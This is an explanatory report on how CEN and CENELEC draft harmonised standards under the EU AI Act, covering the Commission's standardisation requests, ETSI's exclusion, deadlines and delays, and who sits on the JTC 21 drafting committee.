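# How EU harmonised standards for AI are drafted, and whether industry-led standards outpace rights-based ones

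## What harmonised standards are and what the AI Act asks of them

A harmonised standard is a technical document that a European standards organisation writes at the European Commission's request to support an EU law. Companies use these standards to show that their products comply with the law. The EU has relied on them for decades for goods such as toys, lifts and medical devices, and the AI Act of 2024 (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) extended this approach to artificial intelligence. The Act places broad duties on companies that sell AI systems for sensitive uses such as hiring or credit scoring, and leaves much of the technical detail to two private associations, CEN and CENELEC.

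The standards have come late. By the end of July 2026 CEN and CENELEC had published the first AI Act standard, EN 18286, which sets quality management requirements for organisations that provide AI systems (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). It gained legal effect on 14 October 2026, when the Commission published a reference to it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette (Digital Policy Alert, *CEN/CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, 2026). Most of the other standards were still being drafted. By then, EU legislators had postponed the duties that the standards support, to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on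 AI, gives the delay in the standards as one reason for the postponement.

### Standards and the bodies that write them

A technical standard sets out an agreed way of making, testing or managing something. It might specify the pressure a valve must withstand and how to test for that, or describe how a company should organise its quality checks, whatever it makes. Nobody has to follow a standard unless a law or contract requires it. Most standards begin as proposals from experts. Hallensleben (2025), in *Generative AI and international standardization*, explains that experts submit these through their national committee once enough organisations, usually companies, see value in a new standard, and that work continues until the participants are close to unanimous. Hallensleben wrote as chair of the committee that drafts the AI Act standards.

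Experts join the drafting of European standards through their national standards bodies, which also vote on drafts and publish the finished texts in their own countries. For example, BSI, the British body, announced its edition of EN 18286 as BS EN 18286 in *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026).

The national bodies make up CEN, the European Committee for Standardisation, which works across most industries, and CENELEC, its counterpart for electrical engineering. EU law recognises a third European organisation, the telecommunications institute ETSI, but the Commission addressed its AI request only to CEN and CENELEC. Worldwide, ISO (the International Organisation for Standardisation) and IEC (the International Electrotechnical Commission) divide the field in much the same way. According to *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*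 (Gornet and Maxwell, 2024), CEN takes just under 33% of the documents it publishes from ISO, while CENELEC takes 73% of its own from IEC.

Each level has its own AI committee. ISO and IEC have worked on AI since 2018 in a joint committee called SC 42. CEN and CENELEC set up theirs, JTC 21, in June 2021, two months after the Commission proposed the AI Act.

### The New Legislative Framework and the CE mark

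Until the mid-1980s, European legislators wrote technical specifications into the laws themselves. Whenever technology changed the specifications, they had to amend whole pieces of legislation, according to the *FAQs Support document for the NLF* from Orgalim, an association of Europe's technology industries. In 1985 legislators adopted the "New Approach", under which a law would contain only "essential requirements", the results a product has to achieve, and standards organisations would work out how to achieve them. In 2008 the EU turned this method into a general template for product laws, the New Legislative Framework. The European Commission's *New legislative framework* page lists 30 laws that follow the template or build on it, including the AI Act and laws on fireworks, lifts and batteries.

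A manufacturer first finds out which laws apply to its product. It then designs the product to meet their essential requirements, either by following a harmonised standard or by using its own technical solution. Next comes a conformity assessment, a documented check of the product against those requirements. For some products the law requires an outside examiner, called a notified body, which is usually a private firm designated by an EU country. The manufacturer compiles a technical file, signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the product. After that it may sell the product in every member state.

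Manufacturers apply the CE mark themselves, and no public agency has to approve the product before it goes on sale, though many consumers take the mark for a seal of official approval. Gornet and Maxwell note that the Commission's guide to product rules treats the mark as an indicator of compliance, not proof, and they cite breast implants and glucose monitors that carried the mark and turned out to be seriously defective. Public control is limited and comes mostly from national market surveillance authorities, which inspect goods already on sale. According to *European product act*, a research briefing for the European Parliament (Ashton, 2026), the authorities checked 102 products per million inhabitants in 2024, and the Commission called market surveillance "insufficient". Much therefore depends on what the manufacturer does before the sale and on the standard it follows.

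### What the AI Act requires of high-risk systems

The AI Act bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and imposes almost no requirements on most AI systems. Its strictest product requirements apply to "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates, for instance in robot-assisted surgery, or because its use appears in a list annexed to the Act. Examples of listed uses on the European Commission's *AI Act* page include exam scoring, credit scoring and software that sorts CVs for recruitment.

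Most of the duties fall on the provider, the organisation that develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. Suppose a company sells software that reads CVs and ranks applicants for employers. The table shows what the company must do under Articles 8 to 15 and Article 17, with an example for each.

| Article | What the provider must do | Illustration: the CV-ranking tool |
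|---|---|---|
| 8. Compliance | Meet the requirements of Articles 9 to 15 in the light of the system's purpose and the state of the art | Judge the tool as a means of selecting people for jobs |
| 9. Risk management | Identify and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life | Consider whether the tool could mark down women or older applicants |
| 10. Data governance | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data, and examine them for bias | Check whether past hiring records leave some groups out |
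| 11. Technical documentation | Prepare documents that let authorities assess compliance | Describe the model, its data and its tests |
| 12. Record-keeping | Build in automatic logging of events | Keep a trace of each ranking |
| 13. Transparency | Give the organisations that use the system clear instructions, including its limits | Tell employers for which kinds of job the ranking is unreliable |
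| 14. Human oversight | Design the system so that people can understand, override and stop it | Let a recruiter overturn a ranking |
| 15. Accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity | Reach an appropriate level of each | Measure ranking errors, and resist CVs with hidden text meant to fool the tool |
| 17. Quality management | Run written procedures for compliance, from design to monitoring after sale | Assign staff to handle complaints and correct faults |

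The European Commission's 2025 request for standards calls Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act the essential requirements. Article 17 instead concerns how the company works, and the software only indirectly. These articles all rely heavily on words like "appropriate" and "sufficiently". The Act does not set a maximum error rate for a ranking tool or specify how many applicants from each group its data must include. Providers need a way to turn those words into engineering decisions, so the ten subjects on which the Commission ordered standards closely follow the articles.

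### The presumption of conformity

If a provider follows a harmonised standard that the European Commission has cited in the Official Journal, authorities must presume that the provider meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Other technical standards do not have this legal effect. In its published answers on AI standards, the Commission describes the presumption as shifting the burden of proof to the authorities, who must disprove conformity.

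For the CV-ranking tool, a cited standard on datasets might contain a procedure for checking whether hiring records represent the people likely to apply. A provider that followed the procedure could point to it when an authority asked about Article 10, and an authority that still suspected a fault would have to show where the data fell short of the law. If the provider ignored the standard, it would have to explain its own method and persuade the authority that it was good enough.

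The presumption of conformity covers only the requirements that the standard covers. EN 18286 deals with quality management, so a company that follows it can't rely on the presumption when an authority questions its training data or error rates. The presumption also applies only to the AI Act, so a rejected applicant can still bring a discrimination claim under equality law.

### From product safety to fundamental rights

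The EU designed this method to address physical harm. The 2012 regulation on European standardisation, which gives harmonised standards their legal basis, mentions health, safety and the environment as matters for technical specifications, but not fundamental rights. In EU law, fundamental rights are those in the EU's Charter, such as non-discrimination and privacy. Other EU laws, such as data protection law, protect these rights by other means. Gornet and Maxwell call the AI Act the first attempt to bring them into product safety law, using harmonised standards and the CE mark.

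Gornet and Maxwell conclude that technical standards cannot certify respect for fundamental rights, because only a judge can establish a violation. A laboratory can test how long a door resists fire, and a standard can set the minimum time. But a minimum for fairness would amount to a permitted level of discrimination, which no court could accept. Whether a given ranking of job applicants discriminates also depends on the job, the applicants and the employer's reasons. Gornet and Maxwell would therefore limit standards to common vocabulary, methods of measurement and sound procedures, and leave regulators and courts to decide what results are acceptable.

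This argument is strong against a reading of the Act in which a CE mark certifies that a system violates nobody's rights, but weaker against a more modest reading. The Digital Omnibus describes the high-risk requirements as a response to specific risks, including bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy and a lack of transparency, and engineers can measure or at least document much of that. The remaining dispute is over how much protection an applicant gets from a standard that requires a check for bias but doesn't say how much bias is too much.

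ANEC, which represents consumers in standardisation, and BusinessEurope, the employers' federation, both object to leaving decisions about values to a committee of technical experts, but their remedies have little in common. Ashton reports that ANEC wants to replace the present system with a permanent, independent mechanism inside the Commission, where legal and technical experts could assess standards against fundamental rights. BusinessEurope wants an early check on draft laws and standardisation requests, partly to keep political issues out of the standards committees.

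### Why a voluntary standard is hard to avoid

The CV-ranking company may legally disregard every harmonised standard, but it would then have to devise its own methods, document why they satisfy each article and risk an authority disagreeing. Gornet and Maxwell cite Advocate General Medina, an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice, who considered this a commercial risk that no manufacturer would take. Medina also saw no realistic alternative to harmonised standards, since other private organisations have no financial reason to develop competing ones.

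The pressure to apply harmonised standards varies with the product. Providers of certain biometric systems can avoid examination by a notified body only if they apply the standards. Providers of recruitment tools assess themselves either way, but applying the standards shifts the burden of proof in their favour and probably attracts customers who prefer suppliers that follow a recognised standard. Medina was also describing product sectors that have had harmonised standards for decades. The first citation of a harmonised standard for AI is only weeks old, and we can still only guess how many providers will work without the standards.

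Other documents are poor substitutes for harmonised standards for now. Companies can already adopt ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation that ISO and IEC published in 2023. But the European Commission says the standard's goals and definitions do not match those of the quality management system that the AI Act requires, so following it gives a company no presumption of conformity. The Commission may also write its own "common specifications" where harmonised standards are missing or inadequate, but these are meant as a fallback. The people who draft the harmonised standards therefore decide much of what the Act means in practice for most providers.

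### The question in three parts

An industry-led standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001, begins with market demand rather than a legal mandate and is written mainly by company experts. A rights-based standard derives its requirements from fundamental rights such as non-discrimination. Critics of the EU's approach say that industry-led standards arrive quickly and in detail, while the EU's own arrive late and address technical matters at the expense of rights. The two kinds are less separate than this criticism suggests, because company experts also sit on the committees that write harmonised standards. They differ mostly in mandate and purpose, and comparing them raises three questions that evidence can answer.

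EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) reports that the Commission puts the average time to develop a European standard at six years, and that in October 2026 it proposed reforms that it expects will cut this to four. That average covers every sector. A fair test of whether industry-led AI standards are faster to develop than harmonised ones has to compare documents on the same subject, from first proposal to publication. It also has to count separately the months that a harmonised standard spends in legal review, a stage that industry-led standards do not have.

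For the provider of the CV-ranking tool, a document's level of detail depends on whether it contains test methods, thresholds and criteria that an outsider could check, or only an instruction to have a procedure. Length is a bad measure of that detail.

Reading the drafts clause by clause would test the criticism that EU standards favour technical matters over rights. If they give exact tests for cybersecurity but only general advice on discrimination, the criticism holds, though the cause could be the committee's make-up, the wording of the Commission's standardisation request or the difficulty of setting standards for discrimination.

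## How the Commission orders the standards

The Commission orders harmonised standards through a standardisation request, a formal decision that fixes the subjects, the conditions and the deadline. Regulation 1025/2012, the EU's law on standardisation, gives it this power. The Commission adopted its first request for the AI Act, M/593, on 22 May 2023 and replaced it on 23 June 2025 with M/613, which expires on 28 February 2027.

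Much of the bargaining takes place before the Commission issues a request. *European standardization in flux*, a study by Hennessy and Mügge published in June 2026, describes how officials draft the text with the standards bodies, experts from the member states and EU-funded organisations representing small firms, consumers, workers and environmental interests. A committee of member states gives its opinion, and the standards bodies then have a month to say whether they accept. After that, the Commission has no formal right to interfere in how they reach decisions or what the standards contain. It can refuse to cite a finished standard, but only years later, so the wording of the request matters a good deal.

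### The request of May 2023

The Commission issued M/593 while legislators were still negotiating the AI Act, which did not enter into force until August 2024. Bitkom (2022), Germany's digital industry association, welcomed the early start because it gave CEN and CENELEC a better chance of finishing on time. But experts had to work from a bill that could still change. The Commission had already warned in its *Draft standardisation request to the European Standardisation Organisations* (2022) that it might amend the request once the Act was final.

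M/613 covers the same ten subjects as M/593. The table lists the subjects, the articles they support, and the main instructions the Commission gave on individual subjects in 2025.

| Subject | Article | Instructions beyond covering the article |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Risk management | 9 | Treat it as a continuous process over the system's whole life, and understand risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity |
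| 2. Governance and quality of datasets | 10 | None |
| 3. Record-keeping through logs | 12 | None |
| 4. Transparency and information for users | 13 | None |
| 5. Human oversight | 14 | None |
| 6. Accuracy | 15 | Require providers to choose, declare and reliably measure suitable metrics, considering risks to health, safety and rights |
| 7. Robustness | 15 | None |
| 8. Cybersecurity | 15 | Take account of the EU's separate cybersecurity law for digital products |
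| 9. Quality management, including monitoring after sale | 17 | Cover technical documentation (Article 11) too, and consider small firms' costs |
| 10. Conformity assessment | 43 | Provide for checks by the provider itself and by an outside body, and consider small firms' costs |

For half of the subjects, the Commission told CEN and CENELEC only to cover every element of the relevant article. These subjects include datasets and human oversight, which both matter a great deal to a job applicant whom a CV-ranking tool has marked down. M/613 refers to a section for specific requirements on human oversight in particular uses of AI, but that section contains none. The Commission was just as brief about robustness, a purely technical subject, so the request doesn't simply favour engineering over rights.

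Standards must include, "where applicable", test procedures and criteria that an outsider can verify objectively. This general condition may have more effect, and engineers can meet it more easily for cybersecurity than for discrimination.

In early 2022 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) complained that the bill relied on accuracy metrics, which can mislead. If only five of a hundred applicants suit a job, a tool that rejects all hundred is 95% accurate but useless. The Commission addressed this criticism in M/593 by defining accuracy as a system's capability to perform the task it was designed for, with statistical accuracy as only one of several possible metrics. *ICCL recommendations in European Commission's AI standardisation request* (Shrishak, 2023) called this a step in the right direction. M/613 contains nearly the same definition.

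### Rights expertise and participation

The Commission's draft request of December 2022 told CEN and CENELEC to gather "relevant expertise in the area of fundamental rights" and to involve small firms and civil society. They had to list these steps in their work programme, give evidence of them in six-monthly reports, and report any "undue interference" that threatened the public interest or the rights of people with disabilities. A Commission policymaker later told Hennessy and Mügge that officials had stressed inclusiveness and rights expertise in the request because private bodies were now handling rights questions.

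Critics doubted that this would be enough. Shrishak notes that M/593 gives the public interest a "prominent role", but could not see how the Commission would check this when some participants' business models may conflict with the public interest. M/613 does little to resolve that doubt. The Commission kept the duty to gather rights expertise, added data protection, and required CEN and CENELEC to report how they ensured that the standards conform with EU law in both fields. But it did not specify how many rights experts to consult or what qualifications they need, and it gave them no vote. CEN and CENELEC could meet the wording of the request by consulting a few specialists whose advice the committee then rejected.

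### The deadlines

The Commission's draft set a deadline of 31 January 2025. The final version of M/593 moved it to April 2025, according to a presentation that the standards bodies gave to member states' officials (Council of the EU, *Standards in support of AI Act*, 2025). A month before the Commission issued the request, *With the AI Act, we need to mind the standards gap* (2023), a commentary from the Brussels think tank CEPS, had called a two-year schedule "possibly unrealistic". In mid-April 2025, CEN and CENELEC told the broadcaster Euronews that the work was behind schedule and would probably finish in 2026 (Kroet, *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act*, 2025).

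### Why the Commission left out ETSI

Table.Media's *AI* (2022) reported in May 2022 on a draft request that named all three European standards bodies, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. By December the Commission had dropped ETSI, the telecommunications institute. CEN and CENELEC only had to consult ETSI while preparing their work programme, mainly on security, where the Commission acknowledged its expertise.

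The recitals of the December draft do not explain ETSI's exclusion, but the Commission had already complained in its February 2022 standardisation strategy that some multinationals had acquired more votes in ETSI than the bodies that represent all stakeholders. Companies, including foreign ones, can join ETSI directly and vote there. CEPS reports that people saw the exclusion as a way to reduce foreign companies' influence, and Hennessy and Mügge call it a deliberate demotion.

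Bitkom objected the same month. It argued that ETSI is where telecoms companies do their standards work, that AI already helps to run their 5G networks, and that moving to other organisations would be expensive for them, especially small firms. Bitkom also considered the voting problem nearly solved. Legislators were about to amend Regulation 1025/2012 so that only national bodies would decide on standards the Commission requests, and ETSI had prepared matching changes to its own rules. The Commission could have included ETSI on condition that it adopted those changes. Bitkom added that ETSI normally works by consensus and seldom votes on standards.

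American critics had attacked the voting reform even before ETSI lost its place in the AI request. *How the EU Is Using Technology Standards as a Protectionist Tool* (2022), from the Washington think tank ITIF, attributes ETSI's worldwide success to its openness to foreign firms. ITIF urged the US government to confront the EU over the change and to prepare countermeasures if that failed. In Brussels, ECIPE's *In Support of Market-Driven Standards* similarly warns that the EU could ruin a successful system by trying to control it.

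Bitkom's point about timing proved sound. Legislators adopted the amendment on 14 December 2022, nine days after the draft was dated, and ETSI changed its rules. The Commission still left ETSI out in May 2023 and again in June 2025. By June 2025 there was also a practical reason, since JTC 21, the joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, had been working on AI for four years. M/613 only requires CEN and CENELEC to take ETSI's work into account where appropriate and to try to cooperate with it. Hennessy and Mügge counted 56 AI standards that ETSI had published or was developing in November 2025, and knew of none that would become a harmonised standard under the request.

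The exclusion may not have kept foreign companies out, because large technology firms also send experts to JTC 21 through the national bodies.

### The replacement of June 2025

CEN and CENELEC warned the Commission of significant delays in September 2024. The European Commission's *Draft standardisation request amending implementing decision C(2023)3215* (2025) is dated 14 January 2025, but the Commission did not adopt the new request until June, about two months after the first deadline. The new request legally repealed and replaced the earlier one, M/593, although catalogues such as iTeh's *M/613* list it as an amendment.

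The Commission's 2023 and 2025 requests covered the same subjects but had different legal purposes. The AI Act was not yet law in 2023, so the Commission asked for standards in support of EU policy on AI. The *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) ordered harmonised standards tied to particular articles of the Act. Each standard must include a table, known as Annex ZA, that matches its clauses to those articles and lists any relevant requirements the standard does not cover. The standards must share a common set of terms and may not contradict the Act's definitions. They may build on international standards only if these are compatible with the Act.

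The Commission also tightened its supervision. CEN and CENELEC now have to report every three months instead of every six. The Commission wants public authorities to take part at every stage of drafting, so that they raise objections while the experts can still change the text.

The adopted decision gives the new deadline as 31 August 2025, only ten weeks after the Commission signed it. This is almost certainly a misprint for 2026. The standards bodies' presentation to the member states in September 2025 gives August 2026, and requiring quarterly reports would make little sense with ten weeks to go. The clause on what happens if CEN and CENELEC refuse the request also seems to cite the earlier request by the wrong number.

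Most of the standards were still unfinished at the end of August 2026. M/613 expires about nine months before the Act's duties for recruitment tools begin, and the Commission will probably have to extend or replace it if the experts are still drafting in February.

### Private expertise and public control

Hennessy and Mügge, political scientists at the University of Amsterdam, argue that the Commission faces a "delegation dilemma". It needs private bodies for technical knowledge that lawmakers lack. But AI standards also involve political choices, such as how much bias may remain in a system, and the Commission doesn't want to leave those to organisations with their own priorities. According to a count CEN and CENELEC published in 2015, only about a fifth of their roughly 19,000 standards are harmonised standards.

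To find out how the Commission handles the dilemma, Hennessy and Mügge compared its dealings with CEN-CENELEC, ETSI and the international bodies ISO and IEC. They read more than fifty documents, including laws, policy papers and public statements, along with ten years of annual reports. Between October 2024 and March 2025 they also interviewed ten people off the record, including policymakers, standards committee members and civil society representatives.

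The Commission's means of influence range from hard to soft. The hard ones rest on law. The EU recognises CEN, CENELEC and ETSI in Regulation 1025/2012 and could withdraw that recognition. It has already used the regulation to change who may vote. The Commission can also refuse to cite a standard. ISO and IEC do not owe their authority to the EU, so with them the Commission relies mostly on soft means, such as persuasion, negotiation and support.

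The Commission also has softer ways to influence standards, including promoting ideas and providing funding. A Commission expert group promoted the phrase "trustworthy AI" in 2019, and the concept later appeared in ISO documents and in JTC 21's plans. The Commission and the EFTA countries (Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland) also pay part of the European standards bodies' costs. Their contribution to ETSI fell from just over €3 million in 2021 to just under €1.5 million in 2023. Nobody has publicly explained the cut, and Hennessy and Mügge do not claim that it was a punishment.

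The Commission also sends officials to meetings. It told the European Ombudsman, in reply to an inquiry, that seven officials were registered with JTC 21 as observers, without voting rights. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every draft standard for the Act. They found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, the way the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. The Commission told the Ombudsman that its representatives explain the law and do not take part in drafting.

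Two JTC 21 members gave Hennessy and Mügge a slightly different account, saying that officials had weighed in when a text conflicted with the Act. Both accounts can be true, because experts who want the Commission to cite their standard have good reason to follow its advice, even if no official writes any of the text. However, a Commission policymaker told the researchers that knowledge of the substance wins arguments in standards committees and political pressure doesn't.

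The evidence is much better on the Commission's formal powers than on what happens in meetings, because anyone can check the laws, the requests and the published accounts. Hennessy and Mügge, who do not sit on the committees, chose their interviewees largely by who was available and willing to talk, and other researchers cannot check the interviews. They are cautious about their own finding on officials' interventions, and listed it as "not observed" in their summary of tactics.

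Hennessy and Mügge's boldest conclusion is that the EU has begun to move towards a public takeover of standardisation. Their most striking example is a shortcut that CEN and CENELEC announced in October 2025 to speed up delayed AI standards. But the interviews had ended seven months earlier, and Hennessy and Mügge do not show that the shortcut resulted from Commission pressure. They say only that it would be exceptional interference if it did.

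### New rules for future requests

Article 40(2) of the AI Act governs the Commission's requests for standards under the Act. The standards must be clear and must be consistent with those for products covered by other EU laws. The Commission must also ask CEN and CENELEC for evidence of their best efforts. The Digital Omnibus added a final subparagraph to Article 40(2) in July 2026.

On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed a much larger change, a new regulation on standardisation that would repeal Regulation 1025/2012. According to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026), the Commission would set clearer deadlines in its requests and clarify when it may use common specifications, the fallback for missing standards. Companies could use interim results to help show that they comply with the law before a full standard is ready.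 The proposal would also allow wider use of technical specifications from outside the European system and let other standards organisations contribute.

That last idea contrasts with the Commission's treatment of ETSI in 2022, when it reduced the number of organisations working on AI standards to keep control of the process. It now wants to involve more organisations to speed up the work. In *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, Adach (2026) welcomed the proposal on behalf of OpenForum Europe, a group that promotes open technology. In SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), published on 3 December, three organisations that represent small firms support the proposal's aims but call for those firms to have a stronger voice. The Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the text, so CEN and CENELEC will probably do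 much of the remaining work on the AI standards under the old regulation.

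## Who sits on the drafting committee

More than 1,000 experts contribute to JTC 21, the committee that drafts the AI Act standards. CEN and CENELEC don't publish the experts' names or employers, so outsiders who suspect that technology companies dominate the committee have had to count the companies' experts themselves. One group of campaigners took the matter to the European Ombudswoman. In November 2026 she found no maladministration by the Commission but urged it to make the process more open.

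### From a national committee to a working group

Suppose the company selling the CV-ranking tool is Dutch, and one of its engineers wants to help write the standard on datasets. She can't apply directly to CEN or CENELEC. Her employer first joins the Dutch standards body, usually for a fee, and she takes a seat on its AI committee. Each national body that follows JTC 21 has such a "mirror committee", which discusses the European drafts at national level. The Dutch body can then appoint her to a JTC 21 working group, where experts write the text, and she gets access to the online platform that holds the drafts.

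In the working group she represents herself and her company, not the Netherlands. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for years, described the drafting process in *Bias baked in*, a January 2025 report by the Brussels campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory. The work often starts with an empty page and an open call for contributions. A company that already has an internal policy on the subject can send it in, and if the group builds on that text, the company will find the standard easy to follow. The members try to reach consensus, and the convenor, who runs the meetings, judges whether they have.

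Delegations from each national body make the strategic decisions at plenary meetings. The head of a delegation has to present the position agreed by the national mirror committee. So if the engineer loses an argument in her working group, she can raise it again in the Dutch committee and try to get it into the country's official comments.

### Attending, commenting and voting

Most of the people who attend JTC 21's meetings have no vote on the standards.

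| Participant | Attends meetings | Comments on drafts | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| National standards body | Yes, through its delegation | Yes | Yes |
| Individual expert from a national committee | Yes, in working groups | Yes, and helps write them | No |
| EU-funded organisation for workers, consumers, small firms or the environment | Yes | Yes, and can help write them | No |
| Commission official | Yes, as an observer | Yes, on how they fit the law | No |
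| Anyone else | No | During the public enquiry, through a national body | No |

In December 2022, Regulation 2022/2480 amended the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012) so that only representatives of national standards bodies may decide whether to accept a request from the Commission, start a project that the request needs, or adopt, revise or withdraw the resulting standard. The change mattered most to ETSI, where companies had votes of their own. It changed little for JTC 21, because the national bodies already did the voting in CEN and CENELEC.

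A company cannot vote under these rules, but it can influence a country's vote by sitting on the national mirror committee. A multinational with offices in several countries can join several of these committees, which the 2022 amendment still allows. Shrishak told Corporate Europe Observatory that in Google's place he would send his best people to the German and French committees and repeat the same position everywhere else. The Dutch software firm, by contrast, has one engineer to represent it on one national committee.

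### The working groups

JTC 21 has five working groups. Working Group 1 includes a strategic advisory group, a forum that checks whether the standards fit together, and a task group on inclusiveness. Working Group 2, on "operational aspects", drafts the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, including EN 18286. The other three deal with engineering, with foundational and societal questions, and with cybersecurity.

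It is harder to establish how many people do the work. For the January 2025 report, the Commission told the campaigners that more than 200 experts were involved and that it had no official statistics. The current figure is more than 1,000, a gap so large that the two figures may count different kinds of member. Only some of these people write the standards. An officer on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty members keep track of the work and at most five draft anything. In 2025, CEN and CENELEC narrowed the number of writers further by turning to a small drafting group for the most delayed standards.

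### Workers, consumers and small firms

Regulation 1025/2012 gives four kinds of interest a right to representation in European standardisation, and the EU funds an organisation for each. Officials call these "Annex III organisations" after an annex to that regulation, not Annex III of the AI Act, which lists high-risk uses. All four follow JTC 21, according to the European Commission's reply to the Ombudswoman, though some do so more actively than others.

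| Organisation | Represents | Role in JTC 21 | Average EU grant per year, all sectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBS (Small Business Standards) | Small firms | Convenes Working Group 2 | €1.65 million |
| ANEC | Consumers | Has experts in every working group | €1.37 million |
| ECOS (Environmental Coalition on Standards) | Environmental interests | Mostly monitors | €833,000 |
| ETUC (European Trade Union Confederation) | Workers | Leads the inclusiveness group and joins technical discussions | €366,000 |

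The organisation for small firms therefore has more than a token role, since it runs the group that drafts three of the most important standards. But the grants pay for work on all kinds of standards, and the trade unions get the least, even though recruitment is among the listed high-risk uses. Natalia Giorgi, who represents ETUC, said that gathering her members' comments while taking part in the meetings was a full-time job.

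Other groups attend without this special status. The Commission names three as active participants: 5Rights, which campaigns for children's rights online; Equinet, a network of national equality bodies; and Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit that examines algorithms for bias. The Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory that civil society has clearly more experts on this committee than on those for other safety laws.

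The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, interviewed people about standards work for *Inclusive AI governance* (2023) and reported that time, cost and opacity kept civil society out. JTC 21 was then less than two years old and its inclusiveness group had only just started, so the interviews predate most of the remedies. Later evidence is similar, though. One expert from a non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory's researchers that getting access to documents alone had taken nine months, while some colleagues had done standards work for twenty years and knew the rules by heart. Experts usually pay their own travel and hotel bills.

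The Commission's 2025 evaluation of Regulation 1025/2012 found that EU money covers most of the four organisations' costs. They still had trouble with the long process, the cost of taking part, the governance of standards bodies and a lack of standardisation skills. The EESC (2026), the EU's advisory body of employers, trade unions and civil society, held a hearing on the subject in March 2026. Guillaume Roty, who heads the Commission's standards policy unit, said there that better participation by all stakeholders was one of the main aims of the coming reform.

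SBS and ETUC set up the inclusiveness group in January 2023. An ETUC representative chairs it, ANEC recently supplied a co-chair, and it meets monthly with some civil society organisations, a few company representatives and the Commission. Its best-known product is a free newsletter on AI standards in Europe and at the international committee, SC 42, which had about 500 subscribers when CEN and CENELEC described it to the Ombudswoman. The November 2025 issue of the newsletter, ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter*, describes all ongoing projects as confidential and refers readers to their national standards body for details. A trade unionist can learn from it that a standard on risk management exists, but not what the current draft would require of an employer's software supplier.

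Civil society experts told Corporate Europe Observatory that they make a difference in the working groups, where a well-prepared person can sway the consensus. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, agreed that participation was higher than usual but wanted to wait for the votes before judging its effect.

### Counting the experts by employer

No public list of members existed, so Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned JTC 21 on their profiles. It added people whom others had clearly described in posts as taking part, and a few more from conference pages and similar sources, for a total of 143. Of these, 54 worked for corporations and 24 for consultancies, together 55%. Another 23 (16%) came from academia and think tanks, and 13 (9%) from civil society. The remaining 29 (20%) fall outside those groups.

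These numbers support the claim that business people outnumber everyone else, but the report's subtitle, *How Big Tech sets its own AI standards*, needs other evidence to support it. More than half of the corporate experts worked for European companies. Nearly a quarter worked for American ones, which comes to about 13 people, or 9% of the whole sample, roughly the same share as civil society. The large American companies differed in that they could send several people each, whereas most European companies had a single representative. The researchers found four current employees each from Microsoft and IBM, two from Amazon and at least one from Google, as well as four people from Huawei, the only Chinese company in the sample.

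The researchers acknowledge that they could not confirm every person's membership and that the true numbers will differ. They see no reason to think that some kinds of expert are more likely than others to mention JTC 21 online. That is doubtful, because a consultant who sells advice on AI standards has a commercial reason to advertise a seat on the committee that a civil servant lacks.

A bigger problem is that a person's employer doesn't indicate how often they attend or whether they have written a line of any standard. Consultants do not have to declare their clients, so it can be unclear whose interests they represent. A company's engineer may also argue for strict tests that the company already passes.

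The inclusiveness group sent the committee's experts an official questionnaire in March 2025. The European Commission told the Ombudswoman that, according to the results, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" make up more than half of the experts. About a year earlier, the Commission had conceded to the campaigners in writing that industry was still the majority.

 

Both counts could be right. If the 24 consultants in the LinkedIn sample called themselves independents, the corporate share would drop from 55% to 38%. But the questionnaire's results are on the standards bodies' password-protected platform, so the public can't check how many experts answered or who counted as an independent.

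The lists that some national bodies publish are better evidence, because they are official and the national bodies hold the votes. Corporate Europe Observatory examined three of these lists, a small sample, and found that industry had more than half of the seats in each. In the French committee, academics and researchers had 18% of the seats and civil society had 4%. The British body still takes part in CEN and CENELEC despite Brexit, and two of the 89 members of its AI committee came from civil society. In the Dutch committee, 30 of the 52 listed members came from industry, and the list had more branches of Philips than civil society organisations.

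### Influence beyond the numbers

Corporate Europe Observatory also interviewed more than ten people active in AI standard-setting, several of them anonymously. One experienced expert recalled hearing people from seven countries voice very similar opinions, then realising that they "all have the same line manager". Dornier had watched an expert defend a comment from another country's expert who worked for the same company. Others said that large companies pay consultants to speak for them in countries where they have no office.

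Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations, including Ireland's, and in February 2024 the company hosted a JTC 21 plenary at its Dublin office. Amazon sponsored the plenary in Turin that November. A head of delegation may not depart from the national position, but one expert explained that how they present it matters a good deal. A delegate can abstain in a way that leads others to object, or ask for clarification at a convenient moment.

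People who agree to talk to a campaign against corporate lobbying are likely to be unhappy with that lobbying, and nobody outside can check the anonymous stories. The most useful source is therefore Sebastian Hallensleben, the committee's chair, who had no obvious reason to criticise his own process. He told the campaigners that large corporations typically have more resources than non-profit groups, even when those groups use everything they have. He also said that many participants prefer standards that describe best practice to standards with enforceable requirements. He defended the committee's openness. In autumn 2024 he had published an overview of its several dozen projects, a step he called highly unusual for a standards committee and a response to the intense public interest.

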